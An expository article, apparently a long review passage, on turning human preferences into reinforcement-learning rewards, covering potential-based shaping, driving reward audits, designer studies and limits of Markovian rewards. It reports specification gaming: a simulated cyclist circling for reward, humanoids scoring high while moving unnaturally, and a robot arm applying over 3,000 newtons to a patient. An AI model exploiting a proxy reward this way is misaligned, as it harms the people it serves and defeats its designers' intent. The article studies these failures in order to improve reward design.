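# Turning human preferences into reward functions: hand-written rewards, specification gaming, and learned or language-based alternatives

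## Reinforcement learning, rewards and reward shaping

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical signal, the reward, as it can. The rule that produces the reward is the reward function. Engineers use the method to make robots walk, to play board games and to adjust the behaviour of chatbots, and in every case somebody has to supply the reward function. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calls this reward specification and notes that many researchers in the field have never had to do it, because they report results on benchmarks that already include reward functions. Anyone who trains an agent for a new purpose does have to do it, and reward design usually means turning instructions such as "fetch the cup", "be careful with it" and "keep out of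 people's way" into a number.

### States, actions and return

The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe. At each time step the environment is in some state *s*. The agent picks an action *a*, the environment moves with some probability to a new state *s′*, and the agent receives a reward *R(s, a, s′)*. For a robot that carries a cup across a room, the state might include the robot's position and speed and the tilt of the cup. The actions are motor commands. The reward might be 100 on delivery and −1 for every step on the way, so that a slower delivery earns less total reward.

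A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The return is the total reward that a policy collects, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there under a given policy, and an optimal policy achieves the highest possible value in every state.

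Training is a search for a policy with a high return. One classic method, Q-learning, keeps a table with an estimate of the return that follows each pair of state and action. After every step, the algorithm moves the relevant estimate towards the reward just received plus γ times the best estimate for the next state. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes a random one to keep exploring. Over many repetitions, the rewards spread backwards through the table, from the states where they arrive to the states that lead there. Modern systems replace the table with a neural network, but the reward has the same role. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, call reinforcement learning theory and its algorithms "completely insensitive to the source of rewards". They count this as both a strength and a weakness, because the framework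 is very general but leaves open what a good reward function would be.

### The reward and the purpose behind it

Their answer separates two quantities that are easy to run together. The reward is what the agent trains on. The fitness is what the designer uses to judge the result. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of automated methods for writing rewards, gives the relation between them in one line, the reward design problem:

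$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\right]$$

Training an agent on a candidate reward *R* in the environment *M* produces a policy, *A_M(R)*. The fitness *F* scores that policy, and the best reward is the one whose trained policy scores highest on average. In the original version, Singh and colleagues score the agent's whole lifetime, including the period when it is still learning. For example, a reward for grasping might add up the gripper's closeness to an object, its contact with the object and the object's height, while the designer cares only about how reliably the trained robot picks things up.

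An agent can achieve higher fitness when its reward differs from the fitness function, as Singh and colleagues showed in a small simulated world. Their agent lives for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by one for each step on which it is not hungry. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a value to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Many produced higher fitness than every reward based on fitness alone. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, and positive rewards for being fed. The gap of 0.04 is a small penalty for thirst, which the fitness function does not include. A Q-learning agent would eventually learn without this penalty that drinking makes eating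 possible, but the penalty helps it do better within its limited lifetime.

Fitness peaked at a thirst penalty of 0.04, and only penalties close to that value did better than none. Some reward functions rewarded quenched thirst so heavily that the agent drank far more often and ate too little.

In a second experiment, food was kept in closed boxes, but in one condition none appeared for the first 10,000 steps, so no behaviour could raise fitness during that period. The best reward still favoured opening boxes. Agents trained on it practised throughout this first half of their lives and collected food at nearly full speed as soon as it appeared.

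A reward is therefore a means to a goal, and its resemblance to that goal is a poor guide to its quality. In these experiments, the fitness was a formula that a computer could evaluate for thousands of candidates, but the designer of a careful robot has no such formula. When the goal is a human preference, *F* is the intended objective, and it may exist only as someone's reaction to watching the robot, so the reward used in training is a proxy for something nobody has written down.

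### Shaping as a learning aid

The thirst penalty is an example of reward shaping, the practice of adding terms to a reward. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, trace the term "shaping" to experimental psychology, where B. F. Skinner found that to train a rat to push a lever, he had to reward any movement toward it. Like the untrained rat, an agent rewarded only at the goal may wander for a very long time before it first earns a reward.

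In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated cyclist to keep its balance and ride to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent earned a reward whenever it headed towards the goal and lost nothing when it headed in the opposite direction. In a passage quoted by Klassen, they report that it "drove in circles with a radius of 20–50 meters around the starting point". The agent earned reward on the half of each circle that pointed towards the goal and received no penalty on the other half. The learning algorithm had worked correctly. This is an early case of what researchers now call specification gaming, in which an agent scores well on the literal objective without doing what its designers intended.

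Klassen reduces the problem to a row of four positions followed by a goal on the right. Every move earns −1, except the last one into the goal, which earns 100. From the left end, the direct ride returns 97. Adding a bonus of 3 for each move to the right between positions raises this to 106, but a move right followed by a move back left now returns 2 − 1 = 1. Without discounting, a cyclist who repeats this loop forever collects more than any ride to the goal returns.

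The fix is to penalize moving away from the goal by as much as the bonus for moving closer. We assign the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, assign the goal 9 as well, and add to each move's reward the potential of the new position minus that of the old. The direct ride still returns 106. Moving right and then back left now returns 2 − 4 = −2, the same as before the bonus was added.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this works in general. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number, the potential, to each state. Add to the reward for moving from *s* to *s′* the term

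$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Then every policy that was optimal under the old reward is optimal under the new one, and the reverse. The reason is a sum that collapses. Along a path through the states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, the added terms, discounted as rewards are, come to

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big) + \big(\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)\big) + \big(\gamma^3\Phi(s_3)-\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)\big) + \dots$$

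Each potential appears once with a plus and once, a bracket later, with a minus. After *T* steps only two terms remain, γ^T Φ(*s_T*) − Φ(*s*₀). As long as the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, the first of these shrinks to nothing as *T* grows. What is left is −Φ(*s*₀), which depends on where the agent started and not at all on what it did afterwards. Every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount, so their order stays as it was. If episodes end, the leftover term could differ from one ending to another, and designers avoid this by giving all final states a potential of zero. (Klassen's row has only one ending, so the 9 at the goal does no harm.)

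Klassen also gives the proof in terms of the action values that Q-learning estimates. Shaping subtracts Φ(*s*) from the optimal value of every action in state *s*, so the best action remains the best. The same subtraction applies to the values of any policy, so a policy that is nearly optimal for the shaped reward is also nearly optimal for the original. This matters in practice because training rarely reaches the optimum.

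Ng and colleagues also prove a converse to the theorem. Apart from multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant, any other change may make a worse policy optimal unless one assumes more about the environment. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) state that for any shaping term without this form, there is some environment in which it goes wrong. A particular bonus may still be harmless in a particular task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result by characterising all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies in a given task.

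Harutyunyan and colleagues reproduced the bicycle's failure on a 20 by 20 grid with the goal in the far corner. With a plain bonus for every move right or down, the agent's performance, averaged over 50 runs, got worse as training went on, because the agent found a cycle that gave positive reward and reached the goal less and less often. When their method converted the same bonus into a difference of potentials, it sped up learning considerably. The benchmark Safety-Gymnasium uses a similar progress reward in its *Goal* tasks, where the agent receives the previous distance to the goal minus the current distance, times a constant. Moving away from the goal therefore loses the reward gained by approaching it. This is the potential-based form without the discount factor γ, whose omission makes little difference when γ is close to 1.

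The theorem allows any choice of potential. If Φ equalled the optimal value of each state, the agent would hardly need to look ahead, but a designer who knew those values would have no need to train an agent. Klassen describes the usual compromise, which is to use a rough estimate. In a grid where four moves out of five succeed, minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8 is a fair estimate of the remaining step penalties. It is less certain how much potential-based shaping helps on hard problems. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* tested it on a humanoid robot and found only marginal gains in learning speed, though the potential-based terms tolerated changes of scale much better than ordinary bonuses. This is to be expected, since the intermediate potentials cancel in the sum whatever the size of Φ, whereas the thirst penalty worked only near 0.04.

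### Shaping as a preference

People also say "shaping" when they add a term to change which policy is best, rather than to help the agent find the best policy under the existing reward. Suppose the robot with the cup can take a quick route of 10 steps that jolts the cup at every step, or a gentle one of 20 steps with a single jolt. With 100 for delivery and −1 per step, and no discounting, the quick route returns 90 and the gentle one 80. When the owner says "carry it carefully", she wants the gentle route to have the higher return.

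A potential-based term cannot make the robot prefer the gentle route, because it would add the same amount to both returns and leave the quick route 10 points ahead. Suppose the potential is high when the cup is level. The robot loses reward when it tilts the cup and regains it when it rights the cup, so a journey full of jolts loses no more reward than a smooth one. The same cancellation that stopped the cyclist from gaining reward by riding in circles also stops the designer from penalising carelessness. Such a term also cannot break a tie between a careful and a careless policy. If the original reward already favoured the gentle route, the term might help the robot find it sooner.

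The designer therefore needs a term that does not cancel, such as a penalty *w* for each jolt. The returns become 90 − 10*w* and 80 − *w*, so the gentle route is better once *w* exceeds about 1.1. Below that, the best policy is as rough as before. If the episode also stops after 50 steps, a robot that never moves scores −50, and standing still beats both routes once *w* exceeds 130. The weight that matches what the owner meant is somewhere between these two values. The theorem of Ng and colleagues does not help find it, because it covers only terms that leave the best policy unchanged.

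Putting the penalty into the original reward and using potentials only to speed up learning is sound practice, and it keeps the two jobs separate. But the guarantee then applies to the reward with the penalty included, along with any mistakes in it, so potential-based shaping doesn't correct a wrong value of *w*.

Encoding a value is therefore harder than speeding up learning. Someone who adds a learning aid can train with it, then score the policy on the original reward to see whether the aid helped. A badly chosen potential slows training and wastes exploration, but, according to the Brown University slides, the damage is limited because the optimal policy stays the same. Adding a preference term changes the reward itself, so the new reward can only be checked against the intended objective, which means a person has to look at the behaviour. A stronger algorithm does not help, because it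 finds the optimum of a mistaken reward more reliably.

### What a task achieves and how

Gupta, Pacchiano and Zhai (2022) observe in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* that a reward in principle only has to specify the task, but in practice designers also add hints about how to complete it. These hints help an agent learn, and it no longer needs them once it has found the solution. Caution, gentleness and consideration also concern how an agent does a task, but the agent has to keep showing them after learning is over.

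Rewarding an agent for completing a task sometimes also encourages it to do the task in the right manner. The Farama Foundation, which maintains a simulator for motorway driving, chose not to reward keeping a safe distance from the car in front. It argues in its documentation that keeping a distance is optimal anyway, since the car ahead could brake at any time. This approach is reasonable where carelessness leads to outcomes that the reward already counts, but it fails where carelessness doesn't lower the agent's reward. Even with no penalty per step, a reward only for delivering the cup favours a hasty robot, because discounting at 0.99 makes 100 points worth about 91 on the tenth step and 83 on the twentieth.

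*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives some evidence that a policy can earn a high reward without behaving as people expect. Two of its authors watched simulated robots and rated separately whether each completed its task and whether it did so in the way they expected. Of 67 policies trained to make a humanoid walk or crawl, 9 earned more than three quarters of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all 9 unnatural. Hand-written policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place earned about as much. In another task, a robot arm scored well at scratching a simulated patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

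The study was very small, with only two raters. A policy that hops backwards is easy to judge, and 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings for the humanoid were zero. The raters had more trouble with subtler behaviour. Across the tasks, their completion scores correlated at 0.83 and their naturalness scores at 0.54, and they were highly confident in fewer than half of their naturalness ratings for the robots that assist patients.

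## Writing a value down as features and weights

Hand-written rewards are commonly weighted sums. The designer chooses some measurable quantities, or features, gives each a weight, and adds up the products:

$$R = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

To turn a word such as "carefully" into a formula like this, the designer decides what the word means for the task, picks features that measure it, combines them and sets the weights. The designer then trains an agent, watches what it does and revises the reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* calls this cycle iterative reward design. Language models can now do much of this work, but the steps are the same, and each can lose part of the original preference.

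### Carrying a glass carefully

Suppose a robot must carry a glass of water across a room "carefully". Someone who says this to a colleague means that the glass should not break, the water should not spill, nobody should have to jump aside, and the furniture should not be damaged. The designer chooses to measure only breakage, because people would complain about it most, and so leaves out the rest of what "carefully" means before anyone has written a formula.

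The next step is to choose a measurement for each feature. The robot's sensors can detect whether it has reached the table, how many seconds have passed and whether the glass has broken. Arrival is a poor measure of delivery, because the robot can arrive with a broken glass. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, tried this step for three features of a car journey and had trouble with all of them. The obvious measure of progress is the share of the route covered. By that measure, a car that always stops halfway does as well as one that completes half its trips and never starts the others, yet the researchers would much rather commute in the second car. Breaking the law leads to fines, hours lost to police and courts, and perhaps prison, which have no common unit. Passenger experience is even vaguer. A driver who brakes late but safely can frighten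 a passenger without changing the collision count, and asking passengers afterwards yields biased answers.

Adding the features together assumes that enough of one makes up for a lack of another. If a trip succeeds only when the car both arrives and hits nothing, a weighted sum may misrepresent that requirement. The weights must also put seconds, collisions and comfort on a common scale. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in money, as government agencies do when they weigh costs against small risks of death (the US Department of Transportation put the value of a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020). They knew of no driving reward that used money as its unit.

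For the glass, suppose that reaching the table adds 10 to the reward, each second subtracts 0.1 and a breakage subtracts 5. The short route takes 10 seconds and carries a 10 per cent risk of breakage, so its average reward is 10 − 1 − 0.5 = 8.5. The safe route takes 30 seconds, so its reward is 10 − 3 = 7. The trained robot takes the short route because its average reward is higher, and it breaks one glass in ten.

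The designer sees the broken glasses and raises the penalty for a breakage to 100. The safe route now scores higher, 7 to −1. Then, on a crowded day, people get in the way on both routes.

| Behaviour | Time | Risk of breakage | Return if a breakage costs 5 | Return if it costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route, ordinary day | 10 s | 10% | 8.5 | −1 |
| Safe route, ordinary day | 30 s | 0% | 7 | 7 |
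| Short route, crowded day | 10 s | 30% | 7.5 | −21 |
| Safe route, crowded day | 30 s | 15% | 6.25 | −8 |
| Standing still until the episode ends | 60 s | 0% | −6 | −6 |

With a penalty of 100 for breaking the glass, standing still on the crowded day earns more than either route, so the robot freezes. Any penalty between 20 and about 87 would have sent it along the safe route on both days, but the designer had no way to tell 80 from 100 because both produce the same behaviour on ordinary days. Whether freezing is a mistake depends on the owner. Some owners would rather wait than accept a 15 per cent risk to the glass, while others would take that risk to get their drink. A penalty of 100 equates one broken glass with 1,000 seconds of delay, but the designer chose it to stop the breakages and never asked the owner about that trade-off.

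Anything not on the list still has no effect on the reward. If the robot takes 30 seconds going around a vase and 29 knocking it over, knocking it over earns 0.1 more reward, however valuable the vase is. A general penalty for disturbing things would cover the vase without naming it, though Knox and colleagues warn that such a penalty shares some of the problems of reward shaping.

People watching a robot can judge only what they can see. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, people's ratings of whether a robot had completed its task had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark's score for a robot arm that handles objects on a table, but 0.36 for robots that assist patients. The researchers attributed the lower correlation to quantities such as contact force, which are hard to judge from video.

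### Eight checks on driving rewards

Knox and colleagues also reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving to see how other researchers had handled these steps. They studied ten closely, which mostly meant writing to the researchers, because only one of the ten had fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode. They then applied eight sanity checks. A reward that fails any of the top four in the table has a fault, while failing any of the others is a warning.

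| Check | Sign of trouble | What the review found |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Terms reward a way of driving instead of an outcome, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 publications used shaping, and 2 more arguably did |
| Preference order | The reward ranks two trips the opposite way from nearly everyone | 7 of 9 rewards ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | Driving earns more than parking even at an unacceptable crash risk | All 9 rewards failed |
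| Learnable loopholes | Agents show a pattern of bad behaviour that the reward encourages | No blatant case, but one car kept to the middle of the track at the expense of its racing line |
| Missing features | An outcome that matters has no term | No count; passenger comfort is the example |
| Redundant features | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count; a collision penalty alongside a repair bill is the example |
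| Trial-and-error design | Designers tune the reward until the agent performs well | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | The publication leaves out part of the problem | 9 of 10 |

The shaping terms included rewards for staying near the centre of the lane and penalties for changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Knox and colleagues argue that a legitimate term, such as the cost of fuel, would not stop a car from accelerating to avoid a collision, because with correct weights the fuel saved is trivial next to the crash. People care about both fuel and crashes, and trading one against the other can make the trip better overall. Nobody values lane-keeping for itself, so an agent can collect more of that reward while the trip gets worse. Eight of the ten publications that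 Knox and colleagues studied closely used shaping, and none of the eight separated it from the task reward or discussed a guarantee like the one Ng and colleagues proved for differences of potentials.

To check the preference order, the researchers compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Of the nine reward functions for which they could calculate both returns, seven gave the crash the higher return. This can happen when the reward for the first half of the trip outweighs the collision penalty, or when the reward function heavily penalizes standing still. The glass robot's original reward function fails the same test, because with a breakage penalty of 5, taking the safe route and breaking the glass earns 2, while standing still earns −6.

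The risk-tolerance check finds the probability of success *p* at which setting out and staying parked earn the same:

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

If the glass robot's penalty for a breakage is 100, a successful trip on the safe route earns 7, a trip with a breakage earns −93 and standing still earns −6. Setting out and standing still have the same expected reward when the probability of success, *p*, is 0.87, so the robot sets out whenever the risk of breakage is below 13 per cent. If the owner would accept at most one broken glass in a hundred crossings, the penalty has to be 1,300.

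For cars, the researchers converted *p* into kilometres per crash by multiplying the length of a trip by (*p*/(1 − *p*) + 0.5). The first term is the number of successful trips per crash at the balance point, and the 0.5 is the half-trip that ends in the crash. They compared the results with accident figures for American drivers aged 16 and 17, adjusted by assuming that drunkenness makes a crash 37 times as likely. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk teenager would earn more by driving than by parking.

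The comparison is rough because the estimate for drunk teenagers is approximate, one of the nine rewards came from a racing game, and the calculation ignores discounting, which nearly all the publications used in training. These errors are unlikely to account for a factor of 2,000.

A designer might defend a small collision penalty as an aid to learning. An untrained agent crashes constantly, and under a heavy penalty it may learn to stay parked before it learns to drive. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but propose that the designer instead choose the penalty society would want, start training with a smaller one, and raise it to the full value as the driving improves.

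### What experts do by trial and error

Trial and error could still work well if people were good at it. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people design rewards this way for an hour each. Seventeen were doctoral students, seven were advanced undergraduates, five were research master's students and one was a postdoctoral researcher. All had used or studied reinforcement learning, though taking a course that covered it in depth was enough to count as an expert.

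The task was a version of Singh and colleagues' hunger-and-thirst world. Each episode lasted 200 steps and was again scored by the number of steps without hunger. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and the four reward values. The first 12 struggled on a six-by-six grid, so the researchers gave the other 18 a four-by-four grid. A reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have been enough, since all the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97 per cent of participants added something to guide the agent.

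The researchers then computed the best policy under each submitted reward and checked whether it scored as well as the best policy under the plain reward. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83 per cent of the rewards passed, but only 47 per cent did when the two were in opposite corners. So more than half the participants had written a reward under which even a perfect learning algorithm would do the wrong thing in some layouts.

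One participant's reasoning shows how this happens. The participant gave 1 to the best state, being fed and not thirsty, and −1 to the worst, being hungry and thirsty. Because they considered avoiding thirst more important than avoiding hunger, they gave 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty and −0.35 to being fed but thirsty. Each number is a sensible judgment of a single moment, but together they make drinking forever the best policy. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking collects 0.3 at every step, while one that leaves to eat may become thirsty on the way and receive negative rewards until it gets back to the water.

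Booth and colleagues found that 83 per cent of participants judged states one by one in this way, while 30 per cent mentioned that rewards add up over time. Noticing this did not always help. One participant warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, yet submitted a reward that gave 0.5 for that state, and it failed when the food was in the opposite corner.

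A reward can also encode the task correctly but suit only the algorithm its designer used. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data too closely. They trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 different rewards, ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed fed, and repeated this with other discount factors and learning rates. The rankings were nearly unrelated, with Kendall's tau between 0.04 and 0.12 (1 means identical orders, 0 unrelated and −1 opposite). They also compared four algorithms on 107 rewards that participants had written. Tau was between −0.08 and 0.13 for five of the six pairs of algorithms, and 0.25 for the sixth. In 30 runs with one of these rewards, agents went without hunger for about 139,000 of a million steps when trained with the DDQN algorithm, and about 15,000 when trained with A2C.

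Changing the discount factor can change which policy is best, so part of the disagreement between rankings at different discount factors may reflect a different task rather than a different learner. The comparisons of learning rates and algorithms do not have this problem, but ten runs per reward leave some noise in the rankings, which pulls tau towards zero.

Booth and colleagues report overfitting in 15 of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. These 15 had tried another reward that beat their final choice by more than 20,000 steps without hunger on at least one of three standard algorithms. That margin is only 2 per cent of the million steps in the test, and the researchers did not use the participants' own algorithms and settings. The result therefore shows that people often passed over a reward that would have worked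 better elsewhere, but it is weaker evidence that they had tailored the final one to their own set-up. Some of the gaps were very large, though. One participant replaced a reward that scored 138,092 with one that scored 1,031.

All of this comes from one small gridworld with an exact score, and errors like these would be harder to notice without that score. Booth and colleagues advise writing the reward twice, once to state the task and once as a setting of the learning algorithm.

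They also see their results as support for the idea in *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) that a written reward is evidence about what the designer wants. The designer chose a reward that works in the situations they had in mind, so the robot should infer which objectives could have led to that choice, and plan cautiously in situations the designer had not considered. For the glass robot, any breakage penalty above 20 leads to the safe route on an ordinary day. The designer's figure of 100 is therefore good evidence that the true penalty is more than 20, but it is little help in deciding what to do in a crowd.

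Designers can also look in advance for situations where a reward fails. The method in *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) searches for environments likely to expose a fault in the current reward and shows them to the designer, who then revises the reward. The environments that helped often did not look difficult. In one case, the automated car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other cars. The method recovered good rewards faster than choosing environments at random or by difficulty, but the designers in these tests were simulated and always answered according to a known set of weights.

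### Comparing a reward's ranking with a person's

Training an agent to find out whether a reward is right takes time and, as Booth and colleagues found, the result depends on the algorithm. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a check that needs no training. A person ranks some examples of behaviour, the designer computes the return of each under the proposed reward, and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well the two orders agree:

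$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X)(P+Q+Y)}}$$

Here *P* is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and *Q* is the number they rank in opposite orders. *X* is the number of pairs with equal returns that the person did not rank equal, and *Y* is the number of pairs with different returns that the person ranked equal. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1. Adding a potential-based shaping term does not change it as long as the behaviours in each pair start from the same distribution of states.

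The paper illustrates the formula with a driving reward that gives 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that crashes on one trip in ten earns 4 on average, so it ranks above parking, but most people would rather stay parked. The reward matches people's preferences on the other five pairs, so it scores (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Because the formula counts every pair equally, a reward that misjudges two nearly identical trips can get the same score as one that favors a dangerous gamble.

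The coefficient also depends on which examples are ranked. Suppose the glass robot's owner ranks the safe route first, then the short route, then standing still, and last a short trip on which the glass certainly breaks. With a breakage cost of 5, the returns are 7, 8.5, −6 and 4, which reverses two of the six pairs and gives a coefficient of 0.33. With a cost of 100, the returns are 7, −1, −6 and −91, and the coefficient is a perfect 1. But the robot still freezes on a crowded day, a case missing from the ranking. Muslimani and colleagues recommend examples that differ widely in behaviour. In their test world, 12 examples gave nearly the same result as 1,200, but that world was another small version of the hunger-and-thirst grid.

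They tested the coefficient there with 11 practitioners, who repeatedly chose between two ready-made rewards. Participants picked the reward that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time when they saw only the rewards, 93 per cent when they also had the coefficient, and 95 per cent when a chart of the rankings was added. Participants also reported less mental effort. The supposed expert's ranking came from the task's own score, so it contained no human error. The time taken to choose did not include producing a ranking.

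Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, in which 11 other practitioners tuned eight weights for a simulated lunar lander. One of the researchers had watched 148 pairs of clips and chosen the better landing in each, and participants saw 15 of these pairs. Everyone saw the return of each clip under their current weights, and six people also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's final rewards landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time on average, compared with 20 per cent for the other five. The difference was statistically significant but depends on very few people. The reported spread for the group without the coefficient is consistent with one participant whose agents landed almost every time and four whose agents never did. The coefficient saved little work, since participants adjusted the weights about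 44 times with it and 50 times without it.

The same researchers therefore built a smooth version of the coefficient that a computer can maximise directly, and used it to learn rewards from the comparisons. On the lunar lander, the learned weights achieved 70 per cent, about as good as the weights people had tuned with the coefficient, while the simulator's own reward achieved 100 per cent. They also tested the method on two simulated robots and on the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where they tried to capture driving styles. From 118 comparisons that favoured timid driving, the method learned a weight of zero for overtaking and a penalty of 2.4 for collisions; the default reward uses 0.5 for both. The resulting drivers collided less, left the track less often and finished in worse positions. When the comparisons favoured aggressive driving, the collision penalty fell almost to zero and the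 weight on overtaking rose to 2.7. The researchers had already chosen overtaking and collisions as the features to adjust in these races, and they labelled the comparisons using measures such as collisions and time off the track, so the experiment shows that comparisons can set the weights for a style once people have decided how to measure it.

### Deriving features from objectives

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, start with the choice of features. The designer lists a task's objectives and asks why each one matters until the answer is something people want for its own sake. For a car journey, "avoid traffic" becomes "minimize time", and "drive smoothly" becomes "minimize passenger discomfort". Each of these fundamental objectives then needs at least one measurable outcome, such as trip duration in seconds.

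This usually produces too many features, some of which overlap. Shi and Knox draw a graph of which outcomes cause which, rate how hard each one is to measure, and compute the set that is easiest to measure while still covering every outcome of interest. An outcome is covered if the designer measures it directly or has covered all of its causes. This avoids counting the same thing twice, but the reward may end up describing how to do the task, which Knox and colleagues had advised against in 2021. For example, if the graph lists speed and distance from people as the only causes of breakage, and both are easier to measure, the reward for the glass robot could score them instead of breakage.

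To set the weights, the designer asks the person to choose between invented outcomes, and each answer rules out part of the remaining range. With the penalty for time fixed at 0.1 per second, the designer might ask the glass robot's owner whether she would accept a 2 per cent risk of breakage to save 20 seconds. If she refuses, her penalty for a breakage must be more than 100. If the true figure lies between 0 and 1,000, ten questions that each halve the range will locate it to within about 1. The same method works with more features, and the number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of features. Because no question repeats what earlier answers have settled, the answers can never contradict one another. A careless answer can therefore rule out the correct weights for good, with no contradiction to reveal the mistake.

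The procedure works only if the person trades delay against breakage at a stable rate and a weighted sum correctly represents their preferences. Any fault in the measurements also becomes a fault in the reward function. For example, Shi and Knox's table lists peak acceleration or jerk as the measure for "minimize collisions", which would penalise an emergency stop that prevents a collision. They prove that their method for choosing features is optimal given the graph and the costs, and they take the bounds on the number of questions from earlier work on optimisation. They report no experiments with people or trained agents.

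## What a single reward signal cannot express

A designer can correct a wrong choice of features or weights. But even if she made no such mistakes and knew exactly what the glass robot's owner wanted, she might not be able to write it as one number per step that depends only on the current state and action. Researchers call such a reward scalar, because it is a single number, and Markovian, because it ignores everything that happened earlier. Most reinforcement learning algorithms need one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, identify three kinds of goal that such a reward usually cannot express: most ways of trading off several objectives, aversion to risk, and demands about what the agent must remain able to do.

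### What it means to express a task

If the task is to follow one particular policy that always takes the same action in the same state, a reward for it always exists. The designer gives 0 when the robot takes that action and −1 when it takes any other. But she must already know the right action in every state. Every wrong action also gets the same penalty, so the robot loses one point whether it pauses for no reason or drops the glass.

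Skalse and Abate therefore use a stronger definition. They take a task to be an ordering of all policies from best to worst, and a reward expresses the task only if its expected returns produce that same ordering. They use this definition because training rarely finds the optimal policy in a complex environment, so the reward must correctly rank the imperfect policies that training does find. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) adopts the same definition for the same reason.

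This standard is strict because one misordered pair of policies among infinitely many counts as a failure, even if the two are nearly identical or no training run would ever produce them. The proofs show that a perfect reward does not exist, but Skalse and Abate do not establish how much an agent would lose by training on the best approximation.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) also studies a definition between these two, in which a task is a set of acceptable policies, and the reward must make all of them optimal and every other policy suboptimal. Some of these tasks have no Markovian reward either. The paper's example is an agent on a grid that may move in any direction as long as it never changes direction. Similarly, the people in a house may not mind whether a robot announces itself with a beep or a light, provided it uses the same signal in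 every room. If a Markovian reward makes always beeping and always flashing both optimal, then a beep and a flash are equally good in each room, so mixing them is optimal too.

This problem is mild because the designer can avoid it by choosing the beep herself. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists, provided the designer has a complete model of a finite environment. They drew sets of acceptable policies at random, mostly in worlds with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no suitable reward. But random sets are a poor guide to the tasks people want. In a small grid with a fire and a slippery floor, the algorithm found a reward for two extremely cautious policies, which never step towards the fire and rely on slips to get past it. So a Markovian reward can express some kinds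 of caution, at least when the designer knows the environment.

### Several objectives at once

Suppose Ana and Ben share a robot and agree to judge each policy by the lower of their two average scores. If the robot works only for Ana, she gets 10 and Ben gets 0, and if it works only for Ben, the scores are reversed. If it tosses a fair coin before each trip to decide whom to serve, each gets 5 on average, which makes this the best of the three policies by their rule. No weighted sum of their scores ranks it above both of the others, because its return is always the average of the other two policies' returns.

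Skalse and Abate prove that this holds in general. If any Markovian reward reproduces an ordering based on the returns from several objectives, then a sum of those objectives with fixed weights reproduces it too. The proof starts by recording how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later occasions discounted. The policy's expected return is each of these frequencies times the corresponding reward, added up. If the ordering depends only on the returns from the separate objectives, two policies that score the same on every objective must also score the same on the single reward. Since all these returns are weighted sums of the same frequencies, this is possible only if the single return is itself a weighted sum of the others. (Skalse and Abate also have to show that the available policies cover enough combinations of frequencies for the last step to work.)

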